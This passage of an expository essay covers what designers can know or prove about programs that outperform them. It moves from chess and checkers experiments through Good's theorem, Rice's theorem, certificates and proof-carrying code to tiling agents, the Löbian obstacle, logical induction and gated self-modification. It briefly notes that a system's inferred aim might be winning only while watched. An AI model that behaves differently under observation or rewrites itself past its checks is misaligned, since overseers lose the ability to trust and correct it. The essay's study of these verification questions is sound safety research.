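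The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values* describes an experiment by Beal and Smith with a real chess program that judged positions by counting pieces. They added to each count a random number worth less than a pawn. Searching five single moves ahead, the random version scored 63% against the version without random numbers. When the program also followed exchanges of pieces to their end before counting, the random version scored 97%. These results look at first like evidence against the engineers.

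The improvement comes from the search. The best of three random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 0.75, while the best of nine averages 0.90. A position in which the program will have nine moves to choose from therefore tends to score higher than one in which it will have three. This leads the program to favor positions that give it more moves, which is usually an advantage in chess. If the program looks only one move ahead, the random numbers make every move equally likely and the benefit disappears.

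In Turing's number puzzle, the speed of a systematic search depends on the direction of counting. Counting up from 51 reaches the answer on the 31st try, while counting down from 199 takes 119 tries. Drawing numbers at random, with repeats allowed, takes 149 tries on average. A fixed order can be very slow if the early part of the range contains no solutions, and in a huge range, searching that part could use up all the available time. Random order protects against this, but it tries some numbers more than once.

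So a systematic search often does as well and may do better. This doesn't undermine Ashby's main claim, because a machine that tries rules in alphabetical order and keeps the winners can also outplay its designer.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a program of this general kind for checkers and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up weighted features of the board, such as how many moves each side had. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. The program set the weights itself, including whether each feature counted for or against a position.

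Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, changed its weights as it played, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed. Alpha compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the two closer. If Alpha won the game, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program made a large arbitrary change to Alpha's weights to get it improving again. Samuel set the weight for being ahead in pieces by hand, because otherwise the program might have learned consistent scores unrelated to winning.

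Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, the program played a better game than he did. He therefore could not have predicted all its moves under the same conditions, and he had no list of good weights to compare with the program's. He did have a criterion, a procedure that kept changes when they led to wins, and a record of results.

The achievement was limited. Samuel was not a strong player, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games against the two men then contesting the world championship. Alpha's victories over Beta were also weak evidence of how the program would do against masters, because self-play tests a program only against itself.

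Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained why a program for such a game has to rely on imperfect judgments. Unlike tic-tac-toe, chess and checkers had no complete theory of perfect play, and Wiener thought that war and business competition had none either. (Checkers has had one since 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.) Without such a theory, Samuel could not show that each move was correct, so his confidence in the program had to come from the results of its games.

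Samuel sided with Lovelace. In a 1960 reply to Wiener, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The weights in his program did follow from what he had put in, but he didn't know what they would be, and the program played better than he did.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The designer of a search or learning program knows what the program selects for, which an outsider may not know. A thought experiment on Arbital isolates how useful this knowledge is.

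A weak player faces Deep Blue. Before each of its moves, she writes down a probability for every legal move. Then she plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which has no chess knowledge. It draws each move at random from the probabilities she would have given for Deep Blue in that position. If she thinks Deep Blue has a 30% chance of castling, RandomBlue castles with 30% probability. In any position, she makes the same forecast of the next move for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has some hope of beating RandomBlue.

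She should also revise her forecast in opposite directions for the two opponents. When Deep Blue makes a move that she thought very unlikely, she should expect to lose by more than before. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so it must have rated this one above all the moves she preferred. The move is probably better than she thought, though Deep Blue may instead have found something wrong with her preferred moves. When RandomBlue makes the same move in the same position, her prospects improve, because it chose at random a move that she had good reason to think poor.

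A real player can hold the same beliefs about two opponents' every move and different beliefs about the result, even though the moves determine the result. A logically omniscient player could not, because she could multiply her probabilities along every possible game, add up the probabilities of the games she loses, and get the same total for both opponents. If that total conflicted with her confidence that Deep Blue would win, she would have to change either her forecasts of the moves or her forecast of the result. Nobody can do this calculation for chess, so a real player's belief about the result has to come from somewhere else, such as Deep Blue's record and the knowledge that it selects moves in order to win.

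### A choice between two moves

Suppose a position has only two moves, and the value of a move is the score that the player who makes it can expect, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The weak player knows that move A is worth 0.50. She is unsure about move B, and estimates its value with a normal distribution with mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.10. By her estimate, B has about a 16% chance of being better than A, because its value would have to be more than one standard deviation above the mean.

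A skilled opponent sees B's true value and picks the better move. The weak player gives a 16% chance that this opponent will pick B. If he does, B is worth more than 0.50, and the average of the normal distribution above that point is about 0.55. A random opponent also has a 16% chance of picking B, but he picks it regardless of its value, so it is worth 0.40 on average when he does.

| | Chance of picking B | Average value if he picks A | Average value if he picks B | Expected result |
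|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled opponent | 16% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.508 |
| Random opponent | 16% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.484 |

The weak player's forecast of the move is the same for both opponents, but her forecast of the result differs by 0.024. When she sees B on the board, she learns the same fact about the move in both cases, yet her estimate of the skilled opponent's result rises from 0.508 to 0.55 and her estimate of the random opponent's falls from 0.484 to 0.40, just as with Deep Blue and RandomBlue. A difference of 0.024 is small, but a chess player makes dozens of choices in a game. A player who gave away this much on each of 40 moves would lose nearly a whole point if the losses added up. In real games they don't add up so neatly, because some moves matter much more than others.

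The weak player can't conclude that a choice will be good just because the person making it is well informed, since the result also depends on what that person is aiming for. An opponent who sees B's true value but wants to lose will pick the worse of the two moves, and his expected result is 0.392, lower than the random opponent's.

### Two objections

One objection is that a player who moves completely at random is also surprising, and that each surprise also makes his opponent surer of the result. This is true, but she becomes surer that she will win. The comparison doesn't require anyone to infer skill from surprise. If the weak player doesn't know which of the two opponents she is facing, a strange move doesn't help her decide, because the comparison is set up so that either opponent was equally likely to make it. She has to know about the opponent's aim and skill already, or learn about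 them from the results of the games.

The other objection is that RandomBlue would never make terrible moves if the forecaster's probabilities were well calibrated. On this view, a forecaster who knows that Deep Blue will never throw away its queen for nothing should assign that move a probability of zero, so RandomBlue would never play it either.

Better probabilities make RandomBlue stronger, but good calibration still leaves it much weaker than Deep Blue, even when none of its moves are absurd. Suppose Deep Blue could sacrifice a piece in each of 100 positions. The sacrifice works in 16 of them, and Deep Blue makes it in exactly those 16. The weak player cannot tell which they are, so she gives the sacrifice a probability of 16% every time, and she is perfectly calibrated. RandomBlue also makes about 16 sacrifices, but they are scattered over the 100 positions, and on average fewer than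 three of them work. It wastes a piece about 13 times and passes up about 13 sacrifices that would have worked.

The gap closes only as she learns to tell good sacrifices from bad ones. If she could do this perfectly, her probabilities would all be 0 or 1, RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue, and she would play as well as Deep Blue herself.

### Good's theorem

The skilled opponent has information that the weak player lacks, and a theorem from decision theory explains why she should expect this information to help him. I. J. Good's *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) proves that free information never lowers the expected value of the best choice. The proof answers the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should collect more evidence instead of acting on the evidence they have.

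Write U(a) for the value of taking action a, and X for something the chooser could observe before acting. Then

average over X of [ max over a of E(U(a) | X) ] ≥ max over a of E(U(a))

The left side is what she can expect if she looks first and then takes the best action, and the right side is what she can expect if she takes the action that looks best now. The left side can't be smaller, because she can ignore what she saw and do what she would have done anyway. It is larger if the observation might change her choice for the better.

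In the example with two moves, someone who cannot see B's value should play A, for an expected 0.500. Someone who can see it expects 0.508, so seeing it adds 0.008. This is a third of the gap between the two opponents. The other 0.016 comes from the random opponent playing B when the information he has suggests that A is better.

One of the theorem's assumptions is that getting the information takes no time and costs no money. A player with two minutes left on the clock may lose the game by stopping to work out exactly what B is worth. Another is that getting the information doesn't affect what anyone else does. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver sees that the other has locked his steering wheel, she will swerve, so he has a reason to lock it if he knows she is watching. She might do better if she shut her eyes and he knew it.

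The most important condition for anyone who judges a system from outside is that the chooser uses the information correctly. Suppose a player sees only a rough estimate of B, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.10. If he allows for the error, he plays B less often and expects about 0.503, which is still better than playing A every time. If he ignores the error and plays B whenever the estimate is above 0.50, he expects 0.498. This is worse than if he had never seen the estimate, because he picks B mostly when the error makes it look better than it is.

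Good's guarantee holds only on average, even for a chooser who does everything right. In any single case, the evidence may be misleading and the better-informed choice may turn out worse.

Strictly speaking, the theorem also doesn't cover a chess program that works out B's value by searching. Both players can see the whole board, so searching adds no new observations. Good knew of such cases and later used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thinking alone, with chess as a leading example. The reasoning still applies if we treat the result of a calculation as an observation, though calculation always takes time.

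An outside forecaster must also assume that the chooser knows everything relevant that she knows and wants the same result. If both are true, she can expect his choice to be at least as good, by her own standards, as the best one she could make, even without knowing what it will be. A passenger relies on this assumption when he lets a local friend drive him to the airport. The assumption fails if the passenger has just heard that a bridge is closed and the friend hasn't.

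### Forecasts when nobody has stated the aim

Sometimes the forecaster has to infer the system's goal from what it has already done. Someone who doesn't know the rules of chess could watch 100 of Deep Blue's victories and notice that they all end with the other side resigning or its king trapped. Arbital suggests that she can predict the next game will end the same way, even though she can't predict a single move, because a short description of past results is a good guess at the goal.

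An observer can know something about the means a system uses without knowing its goal. If explorers found a huge alien machine, they might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way of moving electrical power, and conclude that a capable designer had built the machine for some purpose. They could then reasonably predict that it would go on distributing power efficiently, but they would have no grounds for predicting that they would like what it did with the power.

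An aim inferred from past results is also less certain than one the designer wrote into the program. The 100 victories are consistent with the aim of winning, but they are just as consistent with the aim of winning against opponents of that strength, or of winning while someone is watching. These aims lead to different results only in situations the observer hasn't yet seen. The designer can read the rule her program uses to select moves, though she may have chosen the wrong rule.

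## What can be proved about a program's outputs before it runs

A designer who can read her program's code can sometimes prove, before the program runs, that every output will meet her criterion, rather than just estimate how good the outputs will be. Computer science also has famous results about what nobody can work out from a program's code, but people often think these results rule out more than they do.

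### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This task is called the *halting problem*, and the usual proof that no program can do it is short.

Suppose such a program exists, and call it H. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When we give D its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

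H is wrong about D only because D contains H and does the opposite of what H predicts. D doesn't have to outperform H, whereas the copying argument about Deep Blue needed a system that outperforms its predictor.

Prediction becomes possible with a time limit. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. But the same trick shows that no general method can be much faster. Suppose a predictor could tell in half a million steps what any program would print within its first million. A program could run the predictor on itself, print something other than the prediction, and still finish in time. So a designer can't count on a general shortcut to avoid running a second copy of her program.

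Particular programs often have shortcuts. A loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,000,500,000, almost at once.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. *Rice's theorem* is about properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it sorts every list correctly. It doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains an if-then-else statement, which are often easy to check. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it.

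To see why the theorem holds for sorting, suppose that a program C could always determine whether a program sorts correctly. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts the list it was given. This new program sorts correctly if P stops on x, but never starts sorting if P runs forever. We could therefore use C to determine whether P stops on x, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible.

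Rice's theorem applies to both exact predictions and quality predictions. "Prints 81 on this input" and "never prints a false statement" are both properties of a program's behaviour, so no test can check either one for all programs.

### One method for all programs, or one program

Some programs' outputs can be proved before they run. A one-line program that prints 0 whatever its input will never print 1, and anyone can see this without running it. Running it would give weaker evidence, since a thousand successful runs leave every other input untested. Yampolskiy lists Rice's theorem and problems related to the halting problem among the reasons to think AI unpredictable. He also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who write of theoretical limits on verifying "that a particular piece of code will always satisfy desirable properties" unless we execute it. But Turing and Rice proved no such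 limit for a particular piece of code chosen by its designer.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides, for every program, whether its outputs have a given nontrivial property. A programmer can still write a particular program together with a proof that its outputs have that property.

Some programs behave in ways that can't be proved from a given set of axioms. One example is a program that searches through everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms. A designer who needs a proof can usually avoid writing such programs.

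Programmers accept this kind of restriction every day. Many compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a machine can run, reject code unless they can prove that it will never, for example, try to multiply a name by a date. This means they also reject some harmless code. Suppose a program multiplies a name by a date only if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, the program never makes the error, but the compiler rejects it anyway because it can't determine whether the conjecture is true. Rice's theorem allows a tool like this, which never approves code that could make the error but sometimes rejects code that couldn't. Programmers can rewrite code that the compiler rejects.

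Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from Rice's theorem and similar results that the limits of deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is too strong for a designer who can choose a program she can prove things about. It applies better to someone who has to judge strangers' code, because a hostile stranger can choose programs that are hard to prove things about.

A trained neural network fits neither description, because neither its designer nor an enemy wrote its weights. Most networks perform a fixed number of arithmetic operations for each output, so they always stop, and they accept only finitely many different inputs. In principle we could settle any question about such a network's outputs by trying all the inputs, so these questions are decidable. But even a tiny black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10²³⁶, which is far too many to try one by one.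 In addition, often nobody can state the criterion precisely enough to prove anything about it.

### Irreducible systems at a coarser scale

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, called a different limit *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if no method can find its exact state after n steps with much less work than going through every step. For most of the systems Wolfram had in mind, irreducibility is a conjecture, based on a long failure to find a shortcut.

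His favourite examples are *cellular automata*. The simplest consist of a row of cells, each black or white, which all update together at each step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In rule 146, a cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black now, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it is white. Most starting rows lead to an irregular pattern.

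Israeli and Goldenfeld found in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that some irreducible automata become predictable when viewed in less detail. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a new rule that worked on the blocks. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), simplifying the first row and then applying the new rule must give exactly the same result as running the original automaton and simplifying the last row.

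For Rule 146, divide the row into blocks of three cells, and call a block dark if all three are black and light otherwise. Three neighbouring cells are all black exactly when the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier, as we can confirm by trying all 32 rows of five cells. By the same reasoning, the seven cells centred on them must have been black two steps earlier, and the nine cells three steps earlier. Nine cells make three blocks, so a block is dark after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were dark at the start. A block will therefore be dark after 300 steps exactly when it and the 100 blocks on each side of it were dark at the start, which we can check without simulating any steps.

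The prediction is certain, but it contains very little information. If the first row is random, the chance that all 603 cells in those blocks are black is 1 in 2⁶⁰³, so the forecast is almost always that the block will be light, which covers seven of the eight patterns of three cells. Israeli and Goldenfeld also looked for simplifications that made the row predictable, but a designer cares about a particular criterion, which may not match any of those simplifications.

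Rule 110 is a harder case. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation if it starts from the right row, so no general method can decide whether a given pattern will ever appear. Rule 110 also becomes much simpler when coarse-grained. This is compatible with Cook's proof because the simplified version leaves out details that the computation depends on.

### A proof that covers every input

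The most direct way to guarantee good outputs without knowing them is to prove that the program meets a criterion for every input. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, the criterion is that the output contains exactly the items in the input, in ascending order.

Insertion sort works the way many people sort a hand of cards. It takes the items one at a time and puts each into a second list, just before the first item there that is larger, or at the end if none is larger. The proof that it meets the criterion follows the second list as it grows:

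1. At the start, the second list is empty. It is in order, and it contains exactly the items taken so far, because there are none.
2. Suppose that at some point the second list is in order and contains exactly the items taken so far. The routine now inserts another item. Everything before the new item is no larger than it, everything after is larger, and the other items keep their order. The list is therefore still in order and still contains exactly the items taken so far.
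3. Step 2 applies each time the routine inserts an item. When no items are left, the second list contains the whole input in order.

The routine also always finishes. Inserting an item takes at most one comparison for each item before it, so sorting a list of 1,000 items takes at most 499,500 comparisons.

Testing could not replace this proof. Twenty different numbers can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 77,000 years. The proof covers all those orders, and lists of every other length, because its reasoning doesn't depend on which list the routine is given. A programmer who gives the routine a million numbers doesn't know in advance which one will end up in the 500,000th place, but she knows that it will be the right one.

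The proof depends on the criterion. If the programmer had required only that the output be in ascending order, she could have proved just as rigorously that a routine always returning an empty list is correct.

A proof's guarantee also depends on the machine behaving as the proof assumes. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* contains a proof of a binary search, a routine that finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written a similar routine for the Java programming language, reported that both had the same fault. To find the middle of the remaining part, they added the positions of its two ends and divided by two. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest whole number that fit in the space provided, and come out negative. Bentley's proof had assumed that the computer's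 numbers had no upper limit. The Java routine had been in use for about nine years before the fault broke someone's program.

Proofs like the one for sorting are hardest to find for systems that outperform their designers. If a chess program searches every line of play to the end of the game, its designer can prove that it plays perfectly. The proof works backwards from the final positions, much as the sorting proof works forwards from the empty list. But such a program would never finish choosing its first move. Programs in actual use stop searching early and rely on estimates, as Samuel's did, so their designers can prove only weaker statements about them, such as that every move will be legal.

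### Checking each answer instead

A designer can also leave the program that finds the answers unproved and prove only that a second program, the checker, rejects every bad answer. As with Turing's number search, it doesn't matter how the first program finds its answers. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker examines one finished output and doesn't have to predict a program's behaviour.

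Factoring is the standard example. To write 8,051 as a product of two smaller numbers, someone can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first that works is 83, the 23rd prime, which gives 83 × 97. Checking this takes one multiplication. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team led by French researchers factored a 250-digit number known as RSA-250. They used better methods than trial division and still needed about 2,700 years of computing time, spread over many processors. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two 125-digit factors in far less than a second.

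A *certificate* is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm that an answer is correct. If the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the answer "yes" is hard to check, but adding the certificate 83 makes it easy. The certificate for a theorem is a proof, which a proof assistant such as Lean can check.

The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve from scratch quickly, in the same sense. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger, which would mean that some answers are easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it. Factoring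 could turn out to be quick even if NP is larger. No one has found a quick method for ordinary computers despite decades of trying, though Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers quickly.

Some criteria don't come with short certificates. A delivery company can easily check that a proposed route visits every customer and is shorter than 1,000 km, but no one knows of a certificate that would always let it quickly check that the route is the shortest possible. Here too, a more modest target makes a guarantee easier to get. In chess, a player can show a forced checkmate in two moves by giving the first move and then an answer to each of perhaps 30 replies. To show in the same way that a move wins in 20 further moves, she might have to answer 30²⁰ sequences of replies, or about 3 × 10²⁹.

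An engineer can sometimes guarantee a correct output from a system that includes a program she doesn't understand by adding a checker and a slower program that she has proved correct. Suppose she has a very fast sorting routine that no one understands. She gives it one second to produce a list, and the checker tests whether that list is in order and has the same items as the input. If the routine produces nothing in that time, or the list fails the check, she runs insertion sort instead. She always gets a correctly sorted list, without knowing anything about the fast routine. If the routine turns out to be useless, she loses only the second and the checking time.

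Checking is harder when the output is itself a program, because the user wants to know how it will behave on inputs that haven't arrived yet. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program includes a proof that it obeys a safety rule. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Their early examples were packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to let through. The rule limited which parts of the computer's memory a filter could read and write. The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient needs to trust only the checker and the rule. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the recipient rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered program also obeys the safety rule.

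### An agent that has to approve its successor

Suppose a program will hand over its job to a new program that is better at it. Vinge's Principle implies that the old program can't list what the new one will do. Arbital states this as a rule that the old program's argument may mention its successor's actions only "inside quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every". The old program may argue that every action its successor takes will be safe, but not by going through the actions one at a time.

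Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called it tiling because a design that approves successors of the same design can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action will achieve its goal. T might be the usual axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the agent's surroundings.

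Suppose that the goal is to keep a reactor from melting down, and that the agent is considering a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that it's safe. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If there is a proof in T that an action is safe, the action is safe.
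3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can verify step 1 by reading the successor's code. It must also prove step 2 in T, but it can't, even though step 2 looks easier because the agent already relies on proofs in T.

### Löb's theorem

The obstacle is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. T can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement can be trusted only when it can already prove the statement.

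The agent can therefore prove step 2 for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to do this for each action the successor might take, which building the successor was meant to avoid. If T could prove step 2 for every statement, it could also prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel had shown how to construct such sentences in arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then φ".

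1. Suppose that T proves S. Then T proves "if T proves S, then φ", because that is what S is.
2. T can also verify its own proof of S, so T proves "T proves S".
3. Putting these together, T proves φ.
4. By the assumption, φ is then true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if T proves S, then φ is true. But this is S itself, and all the reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves S.
6. T can verify that proof as well, and together with S it gives φ.

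The argument holds for any φ. Adding the missing principle to the agent's axioms doesn't avoid the problem. If the enlarged theory includes the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true", then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

She can safely add a weaker axiom. Call the original theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "whatever T₀ proves is true". An agent that reasons in T₁ can prove step 2 for a successor that reasons in T₀, so it can approve that successor. Likewise, an agent that reasons in T₂ can approve one that reasons in T₁, and so on. But each agent can approve only a successor with a weaker theory than its own, so each successor can prove less than its predecessor, even if it is faster and better informed. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, and the last, which reasons in T₀, can't approve another that reasons in T₀.

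The obstacle affects only some kinds of checking. An agent can prove in T that a routine multiplies correctly, so it can safely accept factors from a successor of any strength and check them by multiplying. The obstacle arises when the certificate is a general proof in the agent's own theory, and the agent has to conclude that the proved statement is true.

### Vingean reflection

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, assume an agent that won't act without a proof. They accept that this is unrealistic but give two reasons for starting with it. First, although formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, it is a natural one for reasoning about source code, so they expect a self-improving system to use it when it needs to be very sure about a later version of itself. Second, they think many of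 the same problems are likely to arise in systems that don't rely on proofs.

Fallenstein and Soares named the general problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a technical report whose abstract appears in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Vingean reflection is an agent's reasoning about more intelligent versions of itself. The report considers the usual model of a rational agent, which chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. To calculate this for a successor, the agent would have to work out what the successor would do in each situation, so the model assumes that the agent can already predict a successor more intelligent than itself. A proof can avoid the calculation because a single "for every" statement covers all the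 successor's actions. Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would act on proofs alone, but they thought proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

Researchers have found ways within logic to partly avoid the obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can first prove that their environment has some convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that these properties hold in some environments that can be described with diagrams of causes and effects.

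Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a copy of HOL, a logic that several proof assistants use, inside HOL itself, so that the outer HOL could rely on statements the inner one proves. By Gödel's theorem HOL can't prove itself consistent, so they also had to assume that it contains a sufficiently large collection of objects. Set theorists often make a similar assumption. The HOL construction implements one step in the series of theories and has the same drawback, that the outer logic must assume more than the inner one.

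### Self-trust in logical induction

An agent that reasons with probabilities may not face the obstacle. Löb's theorem is about proof, and in 2013 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That left open whether such an agent could trust its later self.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues comes close to a positive answer for an agent's beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by setting prices in an imagined market, where simple trading programs buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a claim is true. The price of a ticket is the algorithm's probability for that claim. The algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Each day, it has had more time to compute and has access to more proved theorems.

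The market picture makes it easy to see why the algorithm should trust its future beliefs. Suppose that its prices for some series of claims were predictably lower today than they would be next week. A trading program could buy today and sell next week, and repeat this for as long as the pattern lasted. The algorithm must therefore remove such patterns eventually. Write Eₙ(X) for its estimate of a quantity X on day n, and f(n) for some later day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that

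Eₙ(X) ≈ Eₙ(E_f(n)(X))

with an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. Today's estimate matches what the algorithm expects its later estimate to be, although it doesn't know what the later estimate is.

Ordinary probability theory has a similar rule for evidence. Suppose a detective thinks a laboratory test has a 50% chance of finding a match, and that she will be 90% sure of Miss Scarlet's guilt if it does and 30% sure if it doesn't. Then she should be 60% sure today, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If she is only 40% sure, she already expects her confidence to rise on average, so she should raise it now. The algorithm follows the same pattern when the new information comes from its own computation.

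A second theorem corresponds more closely to the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Roughly, if the algorithm supposes that its later self will give a claim a probability of more than 90%, it now gives the claim a probability of at least about 90% under that supposition. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), the algorithm has access to its later beliefs only with limited precision. This helps it avoid contradictions over sentences such as "my probability for this sentence is below 50%". An algorithm with exact access to its own probabilities would contradict itself whatever probability it gave that sentence, but one that is slightly uncertain which side of 50% its probability is on can settle there without contradiction.

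The result resembles a prediction that an output will be good, because the algorithm can rely on the probabilities it will assign later without yet being able to calculate them. But the result applies only to the same algorithm after more computation, not to a successor with a different design. It also concerns what the algorithm believes, not what an agent should do, so an agent can trust its later beliefs completely and still expect to act on them in a way it now disapproves of.

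### Approving later decisions

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Accurate beliefs aren't enough for this. In one of their examples, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows one of the standard decision theories would refuse. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss, even though it will make no factual mistake afterwards.

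Demski and colleagues use *updateless decision theory*, which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following this theory does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays. In one version, the agent compares complete policies at the start and picks the best. It is easy to prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, provided the environment rewards it for what it does and not for, say, the programming language it is written in. But the agent has to predict its whole policy exactly, and even a small machine has far too many policies to compare.

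In the other version, the agent chooses one response at a time. It knows that the same rule will produce its later choices, but not what they will be. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent, too, never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they need much stronger assumptions. One is that each modification can change the agent's response in only one situation. Another is that the agent values its future choice as highly as it would if it already knew which choice was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they concede that it almost violates the principle they set out to respect.

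The agent in this theorem doesn't need to predict the exact output, but it must predict the output's quality as well as it could if it knew the output itself. A weak player's forecast that Kasparov will win falls far short of that, because she can't give his next move the same value he will give it when he finds it.

A natural remedy would be to give the agent the probabilities of a logical inductor, the kind of reasoner Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm implements, but Demski and colleagues explain why this is difficult. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have committed to at the start. At that point a logical inductor has done little reasoning and its beliefs can be almost anything, so committing to a plan based on them would be foolish. The agent needs to use what it has learned by reasoning, except where an earlier commitment would have served it better, and no one has yet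 worked out how to define this. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski produced no theorem about trust, and Demski and colleagues call the decision theory it did produce "not a very good one". Demski and colleagues describe their own theorems as sketches.

### A fixed checker for a system that changes itself

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) starts from systems that people can already build. It describes programs that can rewrite parts of themselves. A small trusted checker, which Amin calls a gate, checks each proposed change before it reaches the running program. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model. It doesn't have to be trusted, but it must supply the evidence that the gate requires.

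One of her examples is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs the one below it, and a program can change the rules of the interpreter running it. The gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, checked by Lean, that everything that worked before will still give the same result. In the original language, the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning because 2 isn't an operation. One proposed change makes a number in that position multiply what follows. The gate accepts it, after which (2 3 4) gives 24 and (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It would make (+ 1 2) give 6, so no valid proof can exist, and the gate rejects the proposal before it takes effect.

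This arrangement avoids the Löbian obstacle because the proofs are about the interpreters, and the system's builders trust Lean without requiring it to prove itself sound. A program can also change the gate's standards, but only through another gate one level higher. Amin does not settle which combinations of gate and system can't work together.

The approach is practical when the designer can state what must never change. In Amin's example, the requirement is that old programs keep their old results, and the gate enforces it however ingenious the proposal is. The requirement doesn't restrict expressions that used to be meaningless, so the gate would also have accepted a change that made (2 3 4) equal 9.

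## What chess and Go show about predicting moves and predicting results

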